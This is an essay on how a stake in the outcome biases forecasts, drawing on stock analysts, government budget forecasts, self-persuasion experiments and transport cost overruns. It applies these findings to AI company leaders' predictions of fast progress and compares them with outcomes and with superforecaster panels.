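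The most accurate tenth of analysts were 41% more likely than others to move up. But among equally accurate analysts, the most optimistic tenth were 90% more likely to move up, which raised their chance from about 2.7% a year to a little over 5%. They were also 38% less likely to move down. Analysts who covered more of their own bank's underwriting clients suffered less for inaccuracy and gained more from optimism. Inaccuracy also mattered less in the boom years after 1995.

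These results don't show that any analyst shaded a forecast, because a brokerage house can get optimistic research simply by hiring sincere optimists.

The bias also seems to grow with the stake. Agrawal and Chen (2008) used data on how analysts' employers earned their revenue, counting potential clients as well as existing ones, and found that recommendations were more favourable where the potential conflict of interest was larger.

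A company's managers may want high forecasts early in the year but a low one just before they announce earnings, so that they can beat it. Ke and Yu (2006) found that analysts who followed this pattern went on to make more accurate forecasts and were less likely to lose their jobs, especially where earnings were hard to predict. This held whether or not the analyst's employer had an investment bank. Ke and Yu think the analysts were pleasing managers in return for private information. If so, the bias in their forecasts changed direction as the announcement approached, and a reader who always subtracted a fixed amount to correct for optimism would have made the last forecasts less accurate.

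### What changed after the 2003 settlement

When the technology boom collapsed, US investigators found that banks had often tied analysts' pay to their willingness to play down the risks of shares they recommended, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Do the Wall Street Settlements Sell Some Investors Short?*. Ten firms settled in 2003 without admitting or denying guilt, and two more joined in 2004. They paid fines and agreed to separate research from investment banking. New industry-wide rules came at about the same time.

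Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative after the settlement and the rules. Analysts with underwriting ties were no longer more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations, but they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Recommendations overall became less informative, partly because many firms replaced five grades with three. In 2012 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed the research and concluded that the settlement and the rules were associated with better recommendations. Twenty years after the settlement, Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* described a new study which found that analysts' top picks had improved for institutional investors but not for ordinary ones.

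It is hard to say how much of the improvement the settlement caused, because the end of a stock market boom would have made analysts more pessimistic anyway. The gap between analysts with and without underwriting ties disappeared, which is better evidence because both groups went through the same crash. But this comparison can't separate the settlement's effect from that of the rules introduced at the same time.

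The settlement's last special conditions ended after the SEC (2025) agreed on 5 December 2025 to drop them and a court approved the change. One had required a chaperone when analysts communicated with investment bankers. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected that analysts might become corrupt again. Robert Cook, who runs FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, replied in *Time to Move On* that an industry-wide rule still forbids bankers to review draft research or influence analysts' pay, and that it covers more than 250 firms the settlement never reached. FINRA wrote that rule, so Cook has a stake in its reputation. His best evidence is a proposed share offering in 2014, when analysts at firms under the settlement and at a firm outside it improperly sought business. That suggests the settlement wasn't a strong deterrent, but the industry-wide rules in force at the time didn't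 prevent the misconduct either.

### Economists who gain from standing out

Economic forecasters can profit from attention, even though most don't profit directly when people expect high growth. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) studied twenty years of US growth forecasts from Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a monthly survey that names its participants. The average of all the forecasts was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, so a forecaster who cared only about accuracy should have stayed close to it. Many regularly strayed far from it, and independent forecasting firms, which depend on publicity for business, strayed furthest.

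*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Lamont, 2002) found that economists' forecasts became more radical as they grew older and more established. Their accuracy got worse, though it should have improved if experience had given them better private information. Lamont concludes that reputation explains the pattern, since established economists have less to lose by being wrong alone, but some of the older economists may just have been using outdated models. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found a similar pattern among stock analysts, with inexperienced analysts more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, even at the same level of accuracy.

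Marinovic and colleagues discuss a possible test for these motives, which compares surveys that publish forecasters' names with surveys that don't. Forecasters who stray to be noticed should have less reason to do so when they are anonymous.

### Governments that forecast their own success

Governments gain more directly from optimism than most economists do. A finance minister who forecasts fast growth can promise more spending or lower taxes without admitting to a larger deficit. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated both growth and the budget balance, and the overestimates were larger for forecasts further ahead.

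| Years ahead | Average overestimate of growth (percentage points) | Average overestimate of budget balance (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

A government that forecasts 4% growth three years from now should, by this average, expect 2.2%.

Some of this bias may be honest error. Forecasters rarely predict recessions, and one global recession makes many countries' forecasts too high at once. Frankel's comparison between countries is better evidence about incentives. Governments in the euro area had to keep their deficits below a limit, and optimistic forecasts let them project that they would. Their forecasts were even more biased than those of other countries, particularly during booms. Countries that joined the euro may have differed in other ways, but Chile's record also suggests that incentives matter. Chile gave independent panels a role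 in its budget forecasts, which weren't too optimistic on average.

International organisations may also bias their forecasts. Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland (2008), in *The Political Economy of IMF Forecasts*, examined the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 157 countries between 1999 and 2005. Countries that voted with the United States at the United Nations received lower inflation forecasts as their own elections approached. Countries that owed the IMF a lot of money received lower inflation forecasts whether or not an election was near. There is no obvious reason why ordinary forecasting mistakes would vary with UN votes and election dates. The debt result is more ambiguous, because the IMF may sincerely expect its own programmes to work.

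### What carries over to AI

The bias in financial and government forecasts tends to grow with the forecast horizon, the size of the stake and the difficulty of checking. It isn't clear how much each contributes, because distant forecasts are usually also the hardest to check. Greater uncertainty about the distant future should produce larger errors in both directions, so it doesn't by itself explain why the bias grows.

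An AI company's statement about a product it will release next quarter therefore deserves more trust than its date for AGI. The date is years away, a great deal of investment may depend on it, and the company can often choose what counts as AGI. A company that wants to avoid inspection is likely to understate danger most when the risk is distant and outsiders can't test the model. A safety group that raises money on its warnings is probably most prone to exaggerate distant dangers.

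The sizes of these biases don't apply to AI forecasts. An 18-point gap in share returns can't be converted into a number of years to add to an AGI date, and analysts' earnings forecasts, unlike AGI forecasts, had a common definition and a result to check against every year.

The research designs might apply better to AI forecasts. Researchers could ask companies and outsiders for the probability of the same event, with the same definition and deadline, much as Lin and McNichols compared pairs of analysts. They would need to check whether the outsiders had stakes of their own, because the comparison only measures one group's bias relative to the other's. They could also ask each company about its rivals' systems. If a company's staff consistently overestimated their own next model but not their competitors', general optimism about AI couldn't explain the difference. But the overestimates could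 still be sincere, since staff may have joined the company because they believed in its approach.

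## Telling a lie from a belief shaped by self-interest

A track record can't show whether an AI company's overestimates are lies or sincere optimism. Researchers have had more success telling the two apart in experiments, where they can randomly assign people a stake and then pay them for saying what they really think.

### How a stake changes what people believe

A stake in an outcome can affect what people believe without anyone deciding to be dishonest, for example by changing what information they look for. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people who expected to have to persuade others that they had done well on a task overestimated their performance. When these people had a chance to learn how they had done, they searched in a way that tended to bring good news.

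People may also check unwelcome evidence more strictly. Suppose a researcher at an AI company reads ten studies, five pointing to fast progress and five to slow progress. Two studies on each side have a serious flaw that a careful reader would find. She checks only the studies that point to slow progress and discards the two flawed ones. She can defend every decision she made, but she is left with five studies for fast progress and three for slow. If she had checked all ten, she would have kept three on each side.

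Preparing to persuade others has a similar effect, because it makes one side's arguments easier to remember. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* gives the example of an auditor who argues that a client should keep her firm because she can help the client succeed. Those arguments will probably influence her later, when she has to report whether the client can stay in business.

### Experiments with randomly assigned stakes

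In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed experiments that they and their colleagues had run on a mock lawsuit. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages about a motorcyclist who was suing a driver for $100,000. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and each guessed what a judge had awarded on the same evidence, with a bonus for accuracy. They then had 30 minutes to settle, with legal fees added every five minutes. Plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'.

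*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a 1995 bargaining experiment in which some participants learned their role before reading the case, and others only after reading it and making their guesses. Pairs who knew their roles from the start were less likely to settle. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, with largely similar results. A stake therefore seems to bias people's judgement mostly while they are taking in the evidence, and less once they have reached a view.

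*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) tested a way to reduce self-serving bias in 98 MBA students. Without the intervention, plaintiffs' guesses exceeded defendants' by an average of $21,783, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. When students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap fell to $4,676 and 4% failed to settle. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected it in their opponent but seemed to think they didn't have it themselves.

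Schwardmann and van der Weele tested self-persuasion directly in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). Their 288 participants took an intelligence test and privately estimated the chance they had come in the top two of a group of four. Half of them already knew they could later earn €15 by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. That half put the chance at 62.0% on average, compared with 57.8% for the rest, although the true average had to be 50%. The difference is only just statistically significant, and leaving out one unusually pessimistic participant makes it insignificant. However, a second experiment with 400 people found a gap of 6.4 percentage points.

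Confidence also helped participants persuade the interviewers. The researchers gave participants a partly random hint about their result, so some became more confident through luck alone. Each extra percentage point of confidence raised the interviewers' estimate of a participant's performance by about a third of a point.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), which surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions. The organisers assigned sides at random and allowed 15 minutes to prepare. Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups gave the same average answers to factual questions. After preparing, each side was more inclined to believe factual claims that helped its case. One question was whether more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free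 travel zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. The gap between the two sides was 7.2 points. They also differed by 5.9 points over how likely the proposition side was to win in other rooms.

An hour of hearing the other side didn't close these gaps, and raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. Experienced and successful debaters were less biased about the facts, but no less biased about their side's chances. The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies. But these debaters had 15 minutes with a side they hadn't chosen, whereas a founder may spend years arguing for a forecast on which her fortune depends. We can't tell from these experiments how far that would shift her beliefs.

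### Error or lie in public works

Outside experiments, researchers usually have only forecasts and outcomes. The long dispute over the cost of roads and railways shows how hard it is to infer lying from these. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the construction costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with the estimates made at the time of the decision to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects. On average, they were 28% higher than estimated, with rail at 45% and roads at 20%.

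Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded, largely by elimination, that lying was the best explanation. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true cost, but the estimates were mostly too low. Honest forecasters should also improve with experience, but the estimates had not improved in 70 years. The researchers found it incredible that a whole profession could stay deluded for so long, especially when low estimates helped to get projects started and the penalties for them were weak. They also drew on interviews by Martin Wachs, in which US transit planners, engineers and economists told him in case after case that they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. They did not claim to have final proof.

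Their argument is weakest where they reject sincere optimism and claim that optimism which follows incentives is really deliberate deception. The debating experiments contradict this, because a randomly assigned incentive changed what people believed even when they were paid to be accurate. It also isn't obvious that planners would have learned from experience, since presumably few of them see many large projects through from first estimate to final bill. Flyvbjerg's later *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) leaves more room for honest error. It proposes that bias comes mainly from psychology in small projects and mainly from strategy in big ones, where political pressure is strongest, but strong pressure could distort sincere beliefs too.

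A second explanation is selection, which can produce overruns without lies or optimism. Suppose ten proposed railways will each cost $100 million. Five of the estimates are $80 million and five are $120 million, so they are right on average. If a government builds the five with the lowest estimates, each will overrun by 25%. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that some bias of this kind appears whenever approval depends on uncertain estimates, and that stricter selection makes it larger. The bias would also persist for 70 years if estimates stayed equally noisy. They accept that there is substantial evidence of deception, but an average overrun is not evidence of it.

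AI forecasts are subject to a similar selection effect. If investors prefer founders who promise the earliest dates, the founders they fund will tend to miss those dates, even if founders' forecasts are unbiased on average.

Projects also change after the first estimate. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed Swedish projects from their first inclusion in the national plan. Projects that moved from early to late planning between one plan and the next became 28% more expensive on average, but costs rose only about 7% between the final go-ahead and completion. Some of the increase during planning paid for a different design. That doesn't clear the planners, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that promoters leave out safety and environmental work which they will have to add later. Sweden also rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan, so the decision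 that matters often comes before the reliable estimate. (Eliasson has a stake of his own, as he is affiliated with the agency that draws up the plan.)

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, call the choice between error and lie a false dichotomy. They have a point, since a single estimate may pass through an honest engineer, a hopeful minister and a consultant who trims the figures. The data from the 258 projects show that the estimates were too low. The claim that they were lies depends much more on Wachs's interviews, which at least concern what planners knew. But his sample was small, and he acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

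### People who join because they already believe

Self-selection of the kind Sean O hEigeartaigh described could produce a large gap between the forecasts of insiders and outsiders. Suppose half of 10,000 AI researchers expect rapid progress and half don't. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second join AI companies, the companies will employ 1,500 people who expect rapid progress and 500 who don't. So 75% of insiders will expect rapid progress, compared with 44% of outsiders. A survey would show a 31-point gap even though nobody had changed their mind or misstated a view.

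Such a gap doesn't show which group is right. Insiders may also know more, because they see unreleased models. Once they have joined, their shares and colleagues may push them further in the direction they already leaned, so a person's forecast can reflect both self-selection and motivated belief. The debating experiments avoid this problem by assigning sides at random, but researchers aren't assigned to AI companies that way.

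### Four tests

Four kinds of evidence can help tell a lie from a belief shaped by self-interest. For each kind, the table shows what we would expect to find under each explanation if someone's public forecast leans towards her interest.

| Evidence | She is lying | Her stake has bent her belief | She took the job because of her views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private records from the same time | Differ from the public forecast | Match it | Match it |
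| Her views before she had the stake | Often more moderate | More moderate | Much the same |
| Conduct that costs her something | Doesn't fit the forecast | Fits it | Fits it |
| Her answers to different audiences | Vary with what she wants from each | Mostly consistent | Consistent |

The strongest evidence of a lie is a private record that contradicts what the speaker said in public. But a low internal figure may be an engineer's guess that the speaker never saw, or a cautious number for the budget. Internal figures can also be strategic, as when a manager sets an impossible deadline to make staff hurry. Internal records seldom become public, although outsiders have seen some of Tesla's on self-driving cars.

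If someone made the same forecast before she had anything to gain from it, the stake didn't create her view. But it may be why she still holds it, because a forecast that was reasonable ten years ago may have been contradicted by a lot of evidence since then. She may also have expected the stake, as anyone who plans to start an AI company has reason to talk up AI beforehand. A change of view after she joins an AI company is just as ambiguous, because she may have learned something there.

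A sacrifice is evidence that someone sincerely believes a forecast if that belief is the best explanation for the sacrifice. A researcher who gives up valuable shares because she expects a catastrophe probably believes much of what she says. But a sacrifice may also bring fame or a better job, and either concern about safety or worry about the stock market could explain OpenAI's delayed listing. A sacrifice is also weak evidence of how likely someone thinks a disaster is. Someone who would resign over a 5% chance of disaster will resign whether she thinks the chance is 10% or 50%. People who have talked themselves into a forecast will make sacrifices for it too, so a sacrifice doesn't make the forecast more likely to be right.

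Suppose a chief executive tells investors that the company's next model will replace most programmers within a year, but tells regulators that it will be a modest improvement. If he means the same model and the same period, he can't believe both statements. But investors and regulators often ask different questions. One group may ask what a model could do and the other what it will probably do. Securities law also makes companies list risks for investors that their executives wouldn't raise in an interview. If the statements come from two executives, the executives may simply disagree. Consistent answers are little evidence of honesty, because a careful liar knows that each audience can find out what he told the other.

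### Why the cause matters for the remedy

Flyvbjerg and colleagues call for financial, professional or even criminal penalties for consistent or foreseeable errors. Such penalties can deter a liar, because she knows that her forecast is inflated. They do much less to deter someone who believes her forecast and so doesn't expect to be penalized. Penalizing every missed forecast would also punish honest people who were unlucky.

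Someone whose belief is shaped by self-interest needs a check from a person who doesn't share her stake, or at least a procedure that makes her consider the other side, as the list of weaknesses did for the MBA students. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) makes a similar distinction. It recommends correcting delusion with an "outside view", which means judging a project by how similar ones turned out. It attributes deception to a conflict of interest between decision-makers and the people they act for.

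Outside checks can work even if no one determines whether a forecaster is honest. Eliasson cites studies that found Norway greatly reduced its cost overruns by having outsiders review early estimates, and Britain reduced its own by adjusting estimates based on how similar projects had turned out. But a liar can offset a known correction, as in the cheap-talk model. If a ministry adds 30% to every estimate, a promoter who wants the adjusted figure to be $100 million will submit about $77 million, while a sincere engineer will submit the same estimate as before.

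## AI companies' predictions of fast progress and how they turned out

An AI company that persuades investors a breakthrough is near can sell its shares for more. Suppose the breakthrough will bring in $100 billion, and investors discount future money at 15% a year because the company is risky. If they expect the money in two years, it is worth about $76 billion to them today. If they expect it in ten years, it is worth about $25 billion, a third as much. A short timeline also gives an engineer a reason to join now instead of finishing a doctorate.

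It is harder to show that such predictions have brought in money. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic as the only AI company known to its author to have an official date for AGI in late 2025. A year later, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its share sale. But *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the company's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at already around $65 billion in September 2026, so investors had other reasons to buy. Anthropic also gave its date in policy advice to the White House, where attracting investors is not an obvious motive. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a suspicion in *The Economist* that some of the grandest claims about AI come "with at least one eye on marketing". That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much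 less a company raises if it names a later date.

### The claims and their deadlines

The table lists well-known claims by company leaders alongside forecasts by two sceptics, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models. Much of the wording comes from a yearly collection by jessicata, a writer on the forum LessWrong. Marginal Revolution's *The Intelligence Revolution* (2025) quotes Altman, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* quotes Amodei on code. LeCun's entry is a paraphrase from *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a website that tracks such claims.

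| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents "may" appear that "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Missed on most readings |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In "three to six months", AI "is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed on most readings |
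| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | True of some engineers; too hedged to fail |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
| Musk, 2025 | Superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Open, with weeks left |
| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | An automated "research intern" by September | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
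| LeCun, 2024 | Human-level AI is about a decade away | About 2034 | Open |
| Marcus, 2025 | No single system will solve more than four of a list of hard tasks | End of 2025 | Correct |
| Marcus, on a July 2025 forecast of AI breakthroughs in mathematics | "pure fantasy" | None | Wrong |

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated in October 2025 that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into shared projects. Amodei had told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams". Redwood's author criticised Amodei's claim more than the missed deadline, and noted that he had an incentive to suggest both that he had been right and that AI was improving quickly.

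The author expected the forecast to come true after 9 to 15 months, or two to three times as long as the midpoint of Amodei's range. Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that by January 2026, ten months after the prediction, leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that AI wrote all their code. People who build coding tools presumably rely on them more than their colleagues do, so these reports don't establish the company-wide figure. Amodei had by then made a bolder forecast, telling the World Economic Forum that AI might be handling most or all of software engineering within six to twelve months (Nolan, 2026). That period ends in January 2027.

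OpenAI's forecast of an AI research intern is the companies' clearest success, but OpenAI set the goal, measured the result and announced it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Long Yue (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reported from the same post that by mid-August OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. However, they did little high-level planning, and complex tasks still needed human help. A company can also make this kind of forecast come true by spending more on the work, so success is weaker evidence of its judgement than a correct forecast about a rival would be.

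Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" is much more ambitious. Its definition includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood's author took it to imply that AI could do essentially all AI research without human help, and proposed calling the prediction wrong if AI clearly couldn't do this by July 2027. He gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

That estimate may have been too low. It was based partly on a trend in tests by METR, an evaluation group that measures the length of software tasks AI models can complete, in terms of how long the tasks take people. If the trend had continued, models would have completed three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but one passed that mark in May. AI has also met one part of Anthropic's definition, the ability to prove unsolved theorems. But OpenAI wrote in September that people still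 set its research priorities, and it doesn't expect an automated AI researcher until March 2028. If Anthropic is on a similar timeline, its prediction will probably turn out wrong under the demanding reading.

The sceptics' record is mixed too. Marcus was right that no system would pass more than four of the tasks from his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, although one of jessicata's readers thought that the newest models could pass a task she had marked as unsolved. He was wrong about mathematics, where he dismissed a forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and one of the few people to predict AI's breakthroughs in the field. Todd notes that in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

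LeCun's forecast could be proved wrong at any time but can't be confirmed until about 2034. If a company predicts that something will happen by 2027, the prediction may come true early, but it can't be proved wrong before the deadline. A count of the claims settled so far therefore depends partly on how many of each kind it includes.

### Forecasters with less at stake

Todd's comparison, published on 24 October 2026, covers about 18 months and measures how far off different groups were. The general public and superforecasters (people with top records in past forecasting tournaments) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd thought anyone who had taken their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would "have done pretty well".

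Three other sources can be used to check parts of this. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers the LEAP panel gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The research group Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's forecasts for 2025, made in a survey by the newsletter and website AI Digest. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports forecasts from 2022 of when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

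| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold medal | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | July 2025 |
| Olympiad gold medal | Experts, 2022 | 2030 | July 2025 |
| An unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | Solution published in September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 40% | 40.7% |
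| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd, for LEAP | 32% | 94% by September |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Longest software task at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The revenue figures are annualised. Todd's forecast of 32% was higher than most panellists' forecasts, but the eventual score was 94%. The LEAP survey was still open when METR published the 3.1-hour result, so AI had almost reached the experts' year-end figure with more than seven months of the year left.

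Todd has a stake in this verdict. In March 2025 he argued in an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many critics accused him of falling for company hype. A finding that almost everyone underestimated the speed of progress makes that article look better, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. However, others ran most of the surveys he relied on, and he reported his own failures, including an estimate of 7% that AI would solve such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. His median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

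Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* adds to Todd's evidence that superforecasters have been too slow. It examined 38 questions from 2022 and found that respondents, especially superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters have since raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, more than experts (0.20) or the public (0.07).

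Half of the respondents to AI Digest's survey expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's review found that the respondents as a group made close forecasts on most technical tests, but those who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than the rest, and if anything slightly worse. They also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when the actual figure was about 0.6%.

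Respondents' median forecast for the best score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 62%, but the best model scored 82%. Epoch AI thinks one of the two main reasons for the underestimate was that many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, which might attract scrutiny.

The panels' and companies' forecasts for AGI are still decades apart. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it happened at all. The median superforecaster said 2047. Under LEAP's definition, AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. These dates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, and it is too early to judge the accuracy of either.

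Gizmodo reported in 2025 that LEAP's experts gave the technology leaders' rapid timeline only a 23% chance. That figure needs caution because the Forecasting Research Institute later revised its report over an error in how it had framed a survey question. The question was apparently one that asked panellists to predict the panel's later verdict, so their answers weren't straightforward probabilities that the scenario would happen.

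Outsiders predicted AI's effect on the economy better than the companies did. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there hasn't been one. In a survey of thousands of executives in four countries, nearly 90% said AI had not affected employment at their workplaces in the previous three years (Fortune, 2026). Even on revenue, companies' forecasts haven't always been more accurate than outsiders'. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to an October report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below its earlier projections.

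### How the same people can score one out of five

AI Forecast Ledger judged company leaders much more harshly. On 15 August 2026 it listed 12 predictions. Five had settled, and it marked only one of those correct. Three of the four misses were the claims by Musk, Altman and Amodei with deadlines in 2025, and the other was a 2016 prediction about radiologists by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The correct prediction was that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, the side that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer, had taken in a bet. By 4 September the Ledger had cut its list to 11 predictions, but the score hadn't changed.

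Five claims are too few to measure anyone's accuracy. Forecasters who were right half the time would have about a 19% chance of getting at most one of the five right, even if the claims were independent.

The site also selects "the loudest public predictions about AI", and people are more likely to notice a claim that AI will soon outsmart everyone than a modest forecast of a test score. Jessicata raises the same problem with her own list, in which eight of the 11 graded predictions about 2025 were wrong because they overestimated progress. She points out that people who make notable near-term predictions tend to expect impressive results. Survey questions avoid some of this selection because everyone on a panel answers them, including people whose views would never make the news.

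Which of two forecasts looks more accurate can depend on whether they are scored as deadlines or by their distance from the actual date. Suppose a chief executive says that AI will pass a test within six months, a panel says within 48 months, and AI passes after 12. If the forecasts are scored as deadlines, the panel was right and the chief executive was wrong. But the chief executive was off by six months, while the panel was off by 36 if 48 months was its best guess. AI Forecast Ledger roughly follows the deadline rule, while Todd's "six to 18 months" reflects distance.

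The wording leaves room for disagreement too. In October 2025, Amodei's forecast about code could have received any of these verdicts, using Redwood's estimates:

| What "the code" means | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Code by all professional software engineers | Wrong by a wide margin |
| Code merged across Anthropic | Wrong, at about 50% |
| Any useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Roughly right |
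| Code merged by certain Anthropic teams | Right |

Redwood thinks most people would have understood Amodei to mean something close to merged code. Jessicata also judged his prediction wrong, and argued that the number of lines was irrelevant because a simple program can generate any number of useless lines.

Whether Altman's prediction about AI agents came true also depends on how it is judged. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* treated it as a failure. A prediction market, *Is Sam Altman right that we will see AI agents materially change...*, used a very strict standard. To count him as right, it required either mass layoffs that news organisations attributed to AI or growth of more than 5% in a measure of US productivity. An agent could have transformed a software company without meeting that standard. On a more lenient standard, Altman could be counted as correct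 because agents were already writing half of Anthropic's merged code. He also wrote only that we "may" see this, so read literally, his prediction couldn't be wrong.

Hinton said it was obvious that within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists". AI Forecast Ledger graded him on whether demand for radiologists fell. The number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, which makes his advice to stop training them look bad. But the increase doesn't show whether software had become better than radiologists at reading scans, which is what he predicted.

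A forecaster's success rate also depends on how partly correct forecasts are counted. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded 69 of its own forecasts and found 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if each partly correct forecast counts as half. The gap between the two rates could be larger for company leaders, whose claims often come true in part or late.

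### Biased but closer

Musk, Altman and Amodei each named a date that was too early, as one would expect given their companies' interests. Yet company leaders still seem to have predicted what AI models would be able to do more accurately than superforecasters, who had much less to gain from any particular answer. In the example of the test, the biased chief executive's date was more accurate than the panel's, and adding a few months would have improved it further. However, a correction that works for six-month claims may not work for predictions about AGI.

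Company leaders' forecasts may have been closer because they had seen unreleased models. Alternatively, people who expect rapid progress may tend to join AI companies, and may have happened to be right this time. The AI Digest results give some support to the second explanation, since many people without access to unreleased models also made good forecasts.

Test scores, task lengths and revenue all rose together as AI improved, so the many questions in these surveys don't amount to many separate tests of the forecasters. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would continue, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, and almost everyone who had hedged this way underestimated progress on most questions at once.

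If AI had instead taken 36 months to pass the test in the example, the chief executive would have been off by 30 months and the panel by only 12. Habitually predicting "soon" works well when progress is unusually fast, but it worked much less well for self-driving cars.

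## Promised dates for self-driving cars

Since at least 2013, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has been predicting when Tesla's cars will drive themselves. These are probably the longest public series of AI deadlines from one person, and most of the deadlines have passed. His record therefore shows how an interested forecaster behaves after missing a date several times, which forecasts of AGI can't yet show.

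Engineers grade self-driving cars by level. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a driver has to supervise it. A Level 4 car needs no driver within certain areas or conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. The system Tesla sells to drivers as "Full Self-Driving" is still Level 2.

### A decade of deadlines

The table lists 11 claims chosen from more than thirty. The wait runs from the day of the claim to the last day that would have counted as on time. Delays run until the event happened, or to 5 December 2026 if it had not happened by then.

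| Date of claim | Claim | Promised wait | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | 24 months | Missed; about 9 years late so far |
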